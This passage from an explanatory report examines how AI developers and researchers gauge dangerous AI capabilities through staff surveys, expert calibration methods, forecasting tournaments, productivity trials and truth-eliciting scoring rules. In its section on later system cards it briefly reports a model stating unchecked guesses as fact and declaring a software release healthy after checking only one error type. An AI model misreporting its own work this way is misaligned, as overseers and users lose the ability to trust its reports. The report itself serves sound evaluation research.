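| After correcting mistakes among the yes answers only | 24 |
| After correcting mistakes on both sides | 24 + 6 = 30 |

Following up only the yes answers removes the 14 mistaken yeses but still counts six people who meant yes as noes. Anthropic could have avoided this by checking all 16 questionnaires for contradictions. For example, a no from someone who said the model multiplied their output by eight would also warrant a follow-up question, and at least one respondent reported a gain that large. METR's word "minor" seems lenient, because the follow-up accounts for the whole difference between five yes answers and none.

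The last objection was that the sample was small. METR recommends surveying more people and describing what access they had to the model and for how long.

### What 0 out of 16 can show

Suppose that Anthropic had drawn the 16 people at random from a large staff, and that all of them had said no without any follow-up. If a share *p* of the staff would say yes, the chance that none of the 16 does is (1 − *p*)<sup>16</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

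*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 0.17

Even if every respondent had said no, about one in six similar employees could still have thought the model likely to reach the threshold within three months. Counting only the 15 people who answered directly, that upper bound is 18%. To lower it to 1%, Anthropic would need about 300 respondents, all saying no. The real bound is higher than these figures because Anthropic did not choose its respondents at random and colleagues tend to share opinions.

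A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't show how that opinion relates to the model's capability. For that, we need to know how staff would answer about a model that could do a junior researcher's job. Similarly, a medical test that comes back negative for 16 healthy people isn't much use until someone has also tried it on people with the disease. Nobody has been able to try the survey this way, because no model that Anthropic accepts as a replacement for a junior researcher has existed. Anthropic expects that such a model would get many yes answers, which is plausible but a guess. Staff could be slow to recognise the change, particularly if they had used the model for only a few days or if their tools made poor use of it.

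METR nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind. It says it would probably have disagreed if it had only the original Risk Report to rely on. But by the time of its review, the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science, and METR's own evaluations supported the same conclusion. Anthropic also privately gave METR some analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR found these helpful but still thought outside evidence was necessary.

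The outside evidence is better than the survey because its results didn't depend on what Anthropic's staff believed. But most of it arrived after the model was released, so it couldn't have informed the release decision. Such evidence would also be much harder to collect for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

Anthropic was cautious about Opus 4.6 at the time, calling the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placing the model in a "gray zone" where the remaining margin was unclear. It also thought it highly probable that near-future models could cross the threshold. The figure of 0 out of 16 does not reflect this uncertainty, so anyone who quotes it should include these caveats.

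### The fourfold productivity figure

In the survey for Opus 4.6, the median answer was a productivity gain of 100%, or twice the output. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a wide range of answers, with a geometric mean of about four times the productivity without AI. A geometric mean is the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, so half the staff could have said two times and the other half eight. The two figures don't form a trend, because Anthropic used different averages and may have asked different questions.

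Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that the fourfold figure has no clear meaning, because Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people spent on it. He lists several things that a fourfold gain might mean:

- Having AI is worth as much to the company as having everyone work four times as fast without it.
- Having AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff of the same quality. This is a smaller gain, because a large group can't divide up work perfectly.
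- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This may be a much smaller gain still, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

Greenblatt's best guess for the first meaning is about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, though he has little confidence in either number. He thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to four. He doesn't work at the company and is guessing rather than measuring, but he shows that the same survey answer is compatible with very different situations. Anthropic wrote that it took the figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience, but it didn't say which meaning it was using, which made the answer harder to interpret.

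The meaning matters because Anthropic uses the figure to estimate how close the company is to doubling the pace of AI progress. It says that doubling progress in this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one it observes, or about 40 times. Greenblatt gets a much lower figure from a simple model. Let *L* be the factor by which AI speeds up researchers and *C* the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. Research then speeds up by:

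*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>

If computing power stays the same, researchers who work four times as fast make research about 2.1 times as fast (4<sup>0.55</sup>). Greenblatt attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Overall progress is therefore about ⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓, or a little over 1.7 times as fast. On this model, Anthropic is right that a fourfold gain in researchers' speed wouldn't double the rate of progress, but the shortfall is small rather than huge.

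The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies his formula to that range.

| Exponent for researchers' speed | Speed of AI progress if *L* is 4 | *L* needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 |

In the bottom row, a true fourfold gain would already have crossed Anthropic's threshold. Even in the top row, the company would need a gain of 21 times, not 40. The formula gives 40 only if the exponent is about 0.25, which would mean that computing power limits research even more than Greenblatt's lowest value implies. That could be true, but Anthropic has not published the estimates behind its claim. Greenblatt also suggests that the survey may mostly record a general impression, so that an answer of "40 times" would correspond to a much smaller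 real gain. In that case both sides could be right about the pace of progress, but outsiders could learn very little from the fourfold figure.

METR asks for a larger survey sample, but Greenblatt of Redwood Research would rather hear from a few employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about forecasting. A large random sample is best for finding out what share of staff hold an opinion, whereas estimating an unfamiliar quantity, such as the first kind of fourfold gain, requires people who know what it means. Greenblatt would also like an outside organisation to conduct the interviews in the same way at several companies, so that developers don't each choose their own wording.

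### Anthropic's four reasons

Anthropic had a particular need to explain the productivity figure because its models had started to improve faster. It combines many benchmark results into a single index and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the comparison began. Anthropic gives what it calls "four independent reasons" for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress:

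1. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and confirmed that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time.
2. The index looks backward. Any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the index can't show what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
3. A fourfold gain in individual productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, because research also depends on computing power.
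4. Staff had made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result by itself. When Anthropic checked, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind.

As Anthropic says, the interviews are the most direct evidence but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. The interviews depend on employees' accounts of where their own ideas came from. Employees know more about this than anyone else, but they may remember their own insights better than the help they got from a tool.

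The second reason concerns timing and adds no new evidence. Greenblatt thinks it gets things backward, because if weaker models had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up even more. The timing is therefore reassuring only if earlier models had contributed little, which the interviews are supposed to establish. If the first reason fails, the timing becomes a cause for concern.

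The third reason combines the staff's productivity estimates with the company's unpublished view of how progress responds to productivity. Its one advantage is that staff who exaggerate their gains make the argument too cautious. An error in the interviews would probably go the other way, by giving AI too little credit. The same bias is therefore unlikely to undermine both reasons, although the disputed conversion from productivity to progress could still undermine the third.

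The fourth again depends on Anthropic's judgement of how to divide credit between its staff and its models. The company investigated claims that AI had done something impressive, so it could find contributions that were smaller than reported but not ones that nobody had noticed, a selection bias it acknowledges. The pattern is still some evidence, since staff who overrate the model in its first weeks may also overrate it in a survey.

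Calling the four reasons "independent" is fair if it means that they are separate arguments, but misleading if readers take it to mean that their errors are unrelated. If each reason had a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors were unrelated, all four would be wrong only 0.16% of the time. But three of them depend on what people at Anthropic believe about AI's contribution to their work, and the other works only if the first is true. The chance that all four are wrong can't be calculated exactly, but it must be well above 0.16%.

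Tests by outsiders are a better check than staff surveys, and Anthropic commissioned some. One group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five main insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test those four. They also found that the model judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The model had very little time, which may have lowered its score, but the problem was unusually easy to check, which suits AI. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

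### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has no section on a staff survey. The company again relied on its experience of daily use of the model, supported by examples from a sample of 886 uses. In 41 uses, the largest group of failures illustrated, the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one, it reported that a software release was healthy after looking for only one type of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the level of Anthropic's human engineers.

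These examples improve on a yes-or-no poll because readers can see the model's mistakes and judge how serious they were. They are harder to use as evidence of an upper limit on the model's abilities, because Anthropic chose them partly for their severity, used Claude to find them, and gives no comparable sample of mistakes by junior researchers. People also state guesses as facts, so a rate of about one in 22 doesn't show by itself that the model couldn't do the job.

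Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, likewise gives no count of staff answers in its assessment of AI research. Daily use was again the most important factor. Anthropic also relied on internal measures that combine direct productivity estimates with records of usage and output. For competitive reasons, it publishes only some of these measures. They showed a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering, but no lasting doubling of progress and no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. The company reasons that its staff would have adopted the model faster if it were a big practical advance.

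Staff judgement therefore still helps to decide whether a model is below the threshold, but outsiders have less to examine. METR could criticise the survey for Opus 4.6 because Anthropic had published the counts and shown METR the questions. The impression that a model "does not seem close" to replacing senior researchers would be much harder to review, because it has no list of respondents, no question wording and no count of people who disagreed.

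## Testing respondents on questions that can be scored

When an opinion can't be checked, it may still be possible to test the person who holds it on questions that can be. A bank can't verify an art dealer's valuation of a painting that will never be sold, but it can ask her to value twenty paintings due at auction next week. If her estimates are close to the sale prices, the bank has some reason to trust her valuation of the unsold one.

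Surveyors can ask each respondent some questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, score the replies, and use the scores to decide how far to trust that person's other answers. This only works if people who do well on the scored questions also do well on the unscored ones, which is harder to establish for questions about extinction than for questions about paintings.

### Cooke's classical model

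The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the "classical model", at Delft University of Technology in the 1980s. He chose the name because the method borrows from classical hypothesis testing. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes its use in 45 expert panels on subjects such as nuclear accidents, volcanoes and flood defences.

The analyst first collects seed questions from the experts' own field. The experts must not know the answers when they reply. For each question, an expert gives three figures: a low one that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals, and if her judgement is sound, the true values should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

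The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. The analyst first calculates:

*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> ln(*s*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *N* is the number of seed questions, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of true values that fell into interval *i*, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share that should have fallen there. *D* is zero when the two shares match in every interval. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *D* at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's ranges are very unlikely to be right.

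Anyone can be well calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so respondents also get an information score, which rewards narrow ones. In its simplest version, the score is the average over all questions of Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub> / *b*<sub>i</sub>), where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability assigned to interval *i* and *b*<sub>i</sub> is that interval's share of the whole plausible range.

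An expert's weight is her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score and averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

In an invented example, ten seed questions have answers between 0 and 100. Three experts guess 50 every time but give ranges of different widths.

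| Expert | Range from 5% to 95% | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20 to 80 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 22% |
| Precise | 35 to 65 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Overconfident | 45 to 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | under 1% |

The overconfident expert has by far the highest information score, but that expert's ranges contained only four of the ten true values when they should have contained nine. Calibration scores in the example differ by a factor of more than 400 and information scores by a factor of less than eight, so the weights depend mostly on calibration. Cooke also designed the weights so that, over many seed questions, experts can't expect to gain influence by giving ranges they don't believe.

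### Whether weighting improves accuracy

Expert weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test has to use other questions. Because the answers to the questions of interest rarely become known, Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination got a better overall score than a simple average of the experts in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted combination scored better in 42.

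Weighting the experts outperformed a simple average because it gave narrower ranges. The simple average was better calibrated, with a mean score of 0.54 against 0.43. A regulator who mainly fears failing to anticipate a disaster might therefore prefer the simple average, whose wide ranges miss the truth less often. Someone who needs a single best guess has more reason to use weights. Compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates, the weighted combination reduced prediction error by 58%, while an equally weighted average of their distributions reduced it by 29%.

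Cooke co-wrote both papers, so he was evaluating his own method. Other researchers got weaker results. Colson and Cooke report that Robert Clemen found weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and that a later analysis of 40 studies by Lin and Cheng found no significant difference. In both analyses, the researchers removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the one they had removed.

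Colson and Cooke object that this procedure is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four fifths of the weight, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, but if removing one question changes the weights this much, the method needs many questions.

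There is good evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the differences between the real experts had also been due to chance, the panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled versions in about two of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. However, only 133 of the 516 experts gave ranges that passed a standard statistical test. They were answering questions in established fields with plenty of measurements, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI researchers to do better.

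Skill in one field may not carry over to another. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, report that experts couldn't adapt their knowledge to very different subjects. They also found that weights from irrelevant seed questions performed about as well as weights from relevant ones, perhaps because the scores partly measure a general habit of giving sensible ranges. With either kind of question, weighting improved the overall score but not calibration. They recommend giving everyone equal weight if no relevant seed questions exist.

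### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect scorable questions with questions about extinction in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the superforecasters had earned their record on questions with short time horizons.

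*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage tournament in which participants forecast alone and in groups, and argued with one another. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about events too far in the future to score, part of the reward depended on predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

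After months of structured debate, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. It also reports that the debate brought the two groups' beliefs very little closer together. These forecasts are now dated, because participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

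The experts' figure is almost eight times the superforecasters'. There was reason to take both groups seriously, because the experts knew more about the subject and the superforecasters had shown that they could forecast accurately. The tournament's short-run questions made it possible to compare the two groups' accuracy once the outcomes were known.

### What the resolved questions showed

By the second half of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend.

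Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
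| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts came closer on all four outcomes. All four resulted from unexpectedly fast improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. For a single outcome, the typical ratio between the two columns favours the experts' view of AI by slightly under 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that figure would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

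Forecasts about climate technology give a further reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilo in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress on both questions and were less accurate. They were different people from the AI experts, but specialists may tend to expect rapid change in their own field. That tendency would have made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate without showing that they understood AI better.

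The institute then checked whether participants' accuracy on short-run questions correlated with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the scored questions was therefore no reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

More results will arrive in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups expected that outcome.

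The institute has since started a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same kinds of people in repeated rounds and asks for their reasons. Experts answer open questions, and the organisers turn the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next round. Many of the questions can be scored within a few years, so the panel can build up a record of its members' accuracy that a single survey can't. The early signs resemble earlier findings, with the institute saying in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

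The panel has focused more on AI progress and adoption than on catastrophe. The institute tends to study risks in separate projects, though it has said later rounds of the panel will include some risk questions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophic outcomes, but its deadlines run as late as 2040, so the results can't yet show who is good at forecasting them.

### METR's randomised trials

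Surveyors can score forecasts, and they can also score people's accounts of how much AI helps them, which METR tested in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to work on large software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI for each task.

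| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
| Programmers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Prediction of outside economists | 39% less |
| Prediction of outside machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with AI and later believed they had taken 80, but they took 119. They timed each task themselves, so the measured result also depends on self-reports. But noting when a task ends is much easier than imagining how long it would have taken with different tools, and the researchers could check much of the work using screen recordings.

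This is the clearest case of shared error among AI surveys. The people using the tools and two groups of outside experts all predicted that AI would save time, but the work took longer with it. The experts had detailed information about the trial and an incentive to be accurate. Without the measured result, a surveyor would have found that the three groups broadly agreed, and might have concluded that the only doubt was whether AI saved a quarter of the time or more than a third.

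The result applied to experienced people working on mature projects with strict quality standards, using tools such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues warned against concluding that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time tasks took by 18% for returning programmers, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for new recruits, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a 6% reduction across the whole sample, well below what the programmers reported.

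METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by late 2025. But METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves her 25% overall. If she keeps four fifths of the tasks AI speeds up out of the trial because she doesn't want to risk having to do them without AI, the trial will find a saving of only about 8%. As AI improves, the results of such trials become more important, but the trials get harder to run because people are less willing to work without AI.

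METR says the first trial is the only one it knows of that compared people's reports with measurements of the same quantity for the same people. The trial gives a strong reason to doubt that people can judge AI's effect on their own work from memory, but it doesn't show how to correct other surveys, such as the one in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. It tested different people with much weaker tools, and its error can be applied in at least two ways, with nothing in the trial to favour either. The programmers believed they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI but actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing four by that factor gives 2.7. They also underestimated the time they took with AI by 39 percentage points. A fourfold gain in speed means taking 75% less time, and subtracting 39 points leaves 36% less, which is a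 gain of only about 1.6 times.

### From scored questions to unscored ones

Skill at forecasting events months away might carry over at least partly to rare events, since it requires careful reading and a willingness to change one's mind. In the tournament, better forecasters did not give detectably higher or lower estimates of risk, but this was a weak test. If the true correlation between forecasting skill and risk estimates were 0.2, and the reliabilities were 0.3 for accuracy over 38 questions and 0.8 for risk estimates, the observed correlation would be about 0.1 by Spearman's formula. With 169 people, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so a correlation of that size could easily have gone undetected.

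Even a larger test would favour people who expect little to change, because that expectation is right for most short-run questions. The no-change rule did so well for the same reason. Someone who always predicts continuity can have an excellent record for decades, but that record doesn't show whether she would notice something unprecedented approaching. Superforecasters did worse than experts on the AI questions, where continuity did not hold, but four related questions are far too few to establish who would recognise the next exception.

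It is also tempting to conclude that people who underestimated AI progress must have underestimated the risk. Part of the argument is right, since AI has to become very powerful before it can cause extinction. If we ignore weaker systems, the probability splits into two parts:

chance of extinction by 2100 = chance that very powerful AI arrives by then × chance that it causes extinction if it does

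Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% came from a 40% chance of arrival and a 0.95% chance of extinction afterwards. Even if she became certain that very powerful AI was coming, her estimate would rise only to 0.95%, less than a third of the experts' 3%. That certainty could close the gap only if she had originally put the chance of arrival at 13% or lower. Faster progress might also raise the chance of extinction afterwards by leaving less time for safety research, but that is a separate judgement that no mathematics benchmark tests.

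Underestimating progress matters more directly for questions about what a model will soon be able to do. But while forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests, programmers overestimated how much it helped them at work. Both mistakes are possible at once because a tool can score well on tests without saving time on a large project. Either mistake could affect the answers when a staff survey asks whether a model could replace a researcher, so it isn't clear whether to adjust them up or down.

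### Seed questions for a staff survey

Cooke and Goossens say that seed questions must be close enough to the real question that we would distrust an expert who got them badly wrong. They describe a Dutch study of flood defences that had to estimate how far off predictions could be for water more than 3.5 metres above a baseline. Its seed questions were about the same kind of error at about two metres, where measurements existed. In a study of space debris, by contrast, the seed questions were about how many tracked fragments had entered orbit in particular years. The experts guessed that the number had grown steadily, when it had varied at random, but they had no reason to know this.

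Questions that can be scored and that resemble a question about extinction are hard to find. Suitable questions for staff surveys are much easier to find, because companies constantly run tests whose results nobody knows in advance, and staff can be asked to predict them.

| Possible seed question | Suitability |
|---|---|
| The model's published score on a well-known benchmark | Poor, because staff have probably seen it |
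| General knowledge, such as the length of a river | Poor, because it doesn't predict skill in an expert's own field |
| The model's result next week on a hard internal task, using tools the company has just built | Good, because it is close to asking what the model could do with better tools |
| The time AI will save on the respondent's next 15 tasks, with AI banned on about half at random | Good for productivity questions, but costly |

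Anthropic could have asked the third kind of question about Opus 4.6, whose result on the chip-code task more than doubled with experimental scaffolding. If Anthropic had asked the 16 respondents to estimate a range for that result before telling them what it was, it would have learned whether they tend to underestimate what new tools can do.

Ten such questions can reveal serious overconfidence, but one is too few. A respondent whose 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time has about a 1% chance of missing four or more out of ten, compared with 83% for a respondent whose ranges contain it only half the time. The questions should depend on different things, though. If one improvement in scaffolding decides all ten results, the company has asked nearly the same question ten times. The flood study had 47 measured values, but many involved the same judgement, so the analysts counted them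 as ten when they compared the study's scores with those of other studies.

The fourth kind of question is less expensive than it sounds. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of work, or roughly $74,000 at its rate of $150 an hour. The greater difficulty is persuading staff to give up AI for half their tasks. As cheaper improvements, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers about employees' gains and surveying the same people again later. In March 2027, it could compare respondents' forecasts for that month with what they report then. This would test whether they can predict their own future opinion, but that opinion could still be wrong.

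Seed questions can also expose errors that everyone shares. In a study of how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the experts' combined forecast, which would happen less than once in 1,000 times if the median were unbiased. A company that found the same pattern among its staff would know that they underestimate its models, even if they agreed closely with each other. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every way of combining their forecasts got a calibration score close to zero. If staff did that badly on the seed questions, no choice of weights would make their survey reliable, and the company would need other evidence that its model was below the threshold.

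## Scoring methods that need no known answer

Seed questions test respondents on things that surveyors can eventually look up. A few methods instead score answers to the unanswerable question itself, by comparing each respondent with the others. This lets surveyors reward an answer about extinction now. If they waited for the outcome, they could only score forecasts if extinction had not happened, which would favour the lowest forecast.

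Some of these methods reward honesty, some reward knowledge that few people have, and others reward agreement with a skilled group. None directly rewards accuracy, which a surveyor needs in order to know the risk.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents answer a question and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. Every answer then gets an information score:

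information score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is the average of everyone's predictions (Prelec uses the geometric mean). Suppose 30% of a developer's staff say that a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the average prediction is 15% for "yes" and 85% for "no". "Yes" scores ln(0.30/0.15) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85) ≈ −0.19. Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions. If the answer and prediction scores are weighted equally, someone who predicted 15% for "yes" loses about 0.07, and someone who predicted 30% loses nothing.

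The score rewards honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence about what other people think. Suppose that 30% of staff would be convinced that a model had crossed the threshold if it had, and 5% if it had not. Every employee knows these rates and initially puts the chance that the model has crossed at 30%. An employee who is convinced raises that estimate to 72% and expects 23% of her colleagues to say "yes". An unconvinced employee lowers it to 24% and expects 11%. Each therefore thinks that employees who disagree with her underestimate how common her opinion is. The table shows the information score each can expect if everyone else is honest.

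| | Says "yes" | Says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who thinks it has crossed | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Employee who thinks it hasn't | −0.44 | 0.01 |

Both do best by saying what they think. But this result depends on everyone starting from the same beliefs, and Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that people's starting beliefs often differ widely in published datasets. The original version also needs a large group, since each person in a poll of 16 moves the actual share by six percentage points. It works only for answers in categories, so surveyors would have to sort probabilities of extinction into bands. Respondents who can talk to each other may also find a dishonest strategy that scores at least as well.

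Most experiments on the truth serum have tested a simpler method, in which researchers tell respondents that honest answers earn the most but don't explain the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings, but those who had to pay gave 44%. People who were told that honest answers earned the most said they would donate 47%. In another experiment, by Barrage and Lee, 81% of students said they would vote for a donation, but only 40% did so when it was real. The same message lowered the hypothetical figure only to 66%.

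These results show that people become more honest when they believe honesty pays, but a made-up scoring rule would have the same effect if people believed it rewarded honesty. Better evidence for the serum itself comes from an experiment in which Weaver and Prelec did not tell respondents that honesty pays and only showed them their scores after each question. Respondents claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. A related method, peer prediction, did badly when people played it repeatedly. They soon coordinated on false answers that paid more, and were less truthful than a control group paid a flat fee.

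At an AI company, the Bayesian truth serum could at best discourage employees from giving answers they don't believe. Even then, a small bonus for a high score would have to outweigh their interest in protecting the value of their shares and their standing among colleagues. The method doesn't correct sincere mistakes, since an employee who honestly misjudges the model can still get the highest possible score.

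### The surprisingly popular answer

The same two questions can also help choose between answers. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. In the example above, 30% of the staff said "yes" and the prediction was 15%, so the rule selects "yes" even though 70% said "no".

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is large and historic, and they expect almost everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority. "No", the correct answer, therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally sure.

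In the staff example, the surprisingly popular answer is right whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, even though the majority says "no" in both cases. If the model has crossed it, 30% say "yes", more than the average prediction of about 15%. If it hasn't, 5% say "yes", less than the average prediction of about 12%. The rule works only if respondents know roughly how many people would be convinced in each case and base their predictions on that.

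Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items with known answers. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. The test most relevant to AI may be the one in which art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging it to be above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each voter. Similarly, if all staff know that no earlier model has crossed a threshold, the majority could outvote the few who have seen new evidence.

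But in these tests, some respondents knew something useful about the correct answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that if the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong. They suggest starting such questions with "Given current evidence", which makes the question more accurate but leaves the truth about the risk unknown.

Respondents can also underestimate how many colleagues hold a view for reasons unrelated to the model. In Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 respondents (28%) thought it was at or near the level of a junior researcher. The rule would have selected the minority's answer if staff had predicted 15% and the majority's if they had predicted 35%, but Anthropic reported no such predictions. Staff who had seen their company dismiss similar concerns might have predicted that very few colleagues would give the minority's answer, and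 the rule would then have selected it because they misjudged how common it was. With only 18 respondents, the margin of error around 28% would have included both 15% and 35%.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. The closer a forecaster is to the other team's median, the more she earns:

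penalty = (own forecast − other team's median)²

If a forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and to work hard, her best guess of its median should be her best guess of the truth. Without that expectation, the incentive to estimate the truth can disappear. Suppose three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from future pandemics. They can win by researching the question or by all writing zero, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. Karger and colleagues show that the all-zero solution fails if everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer and knows that at least one of them will always do the research.

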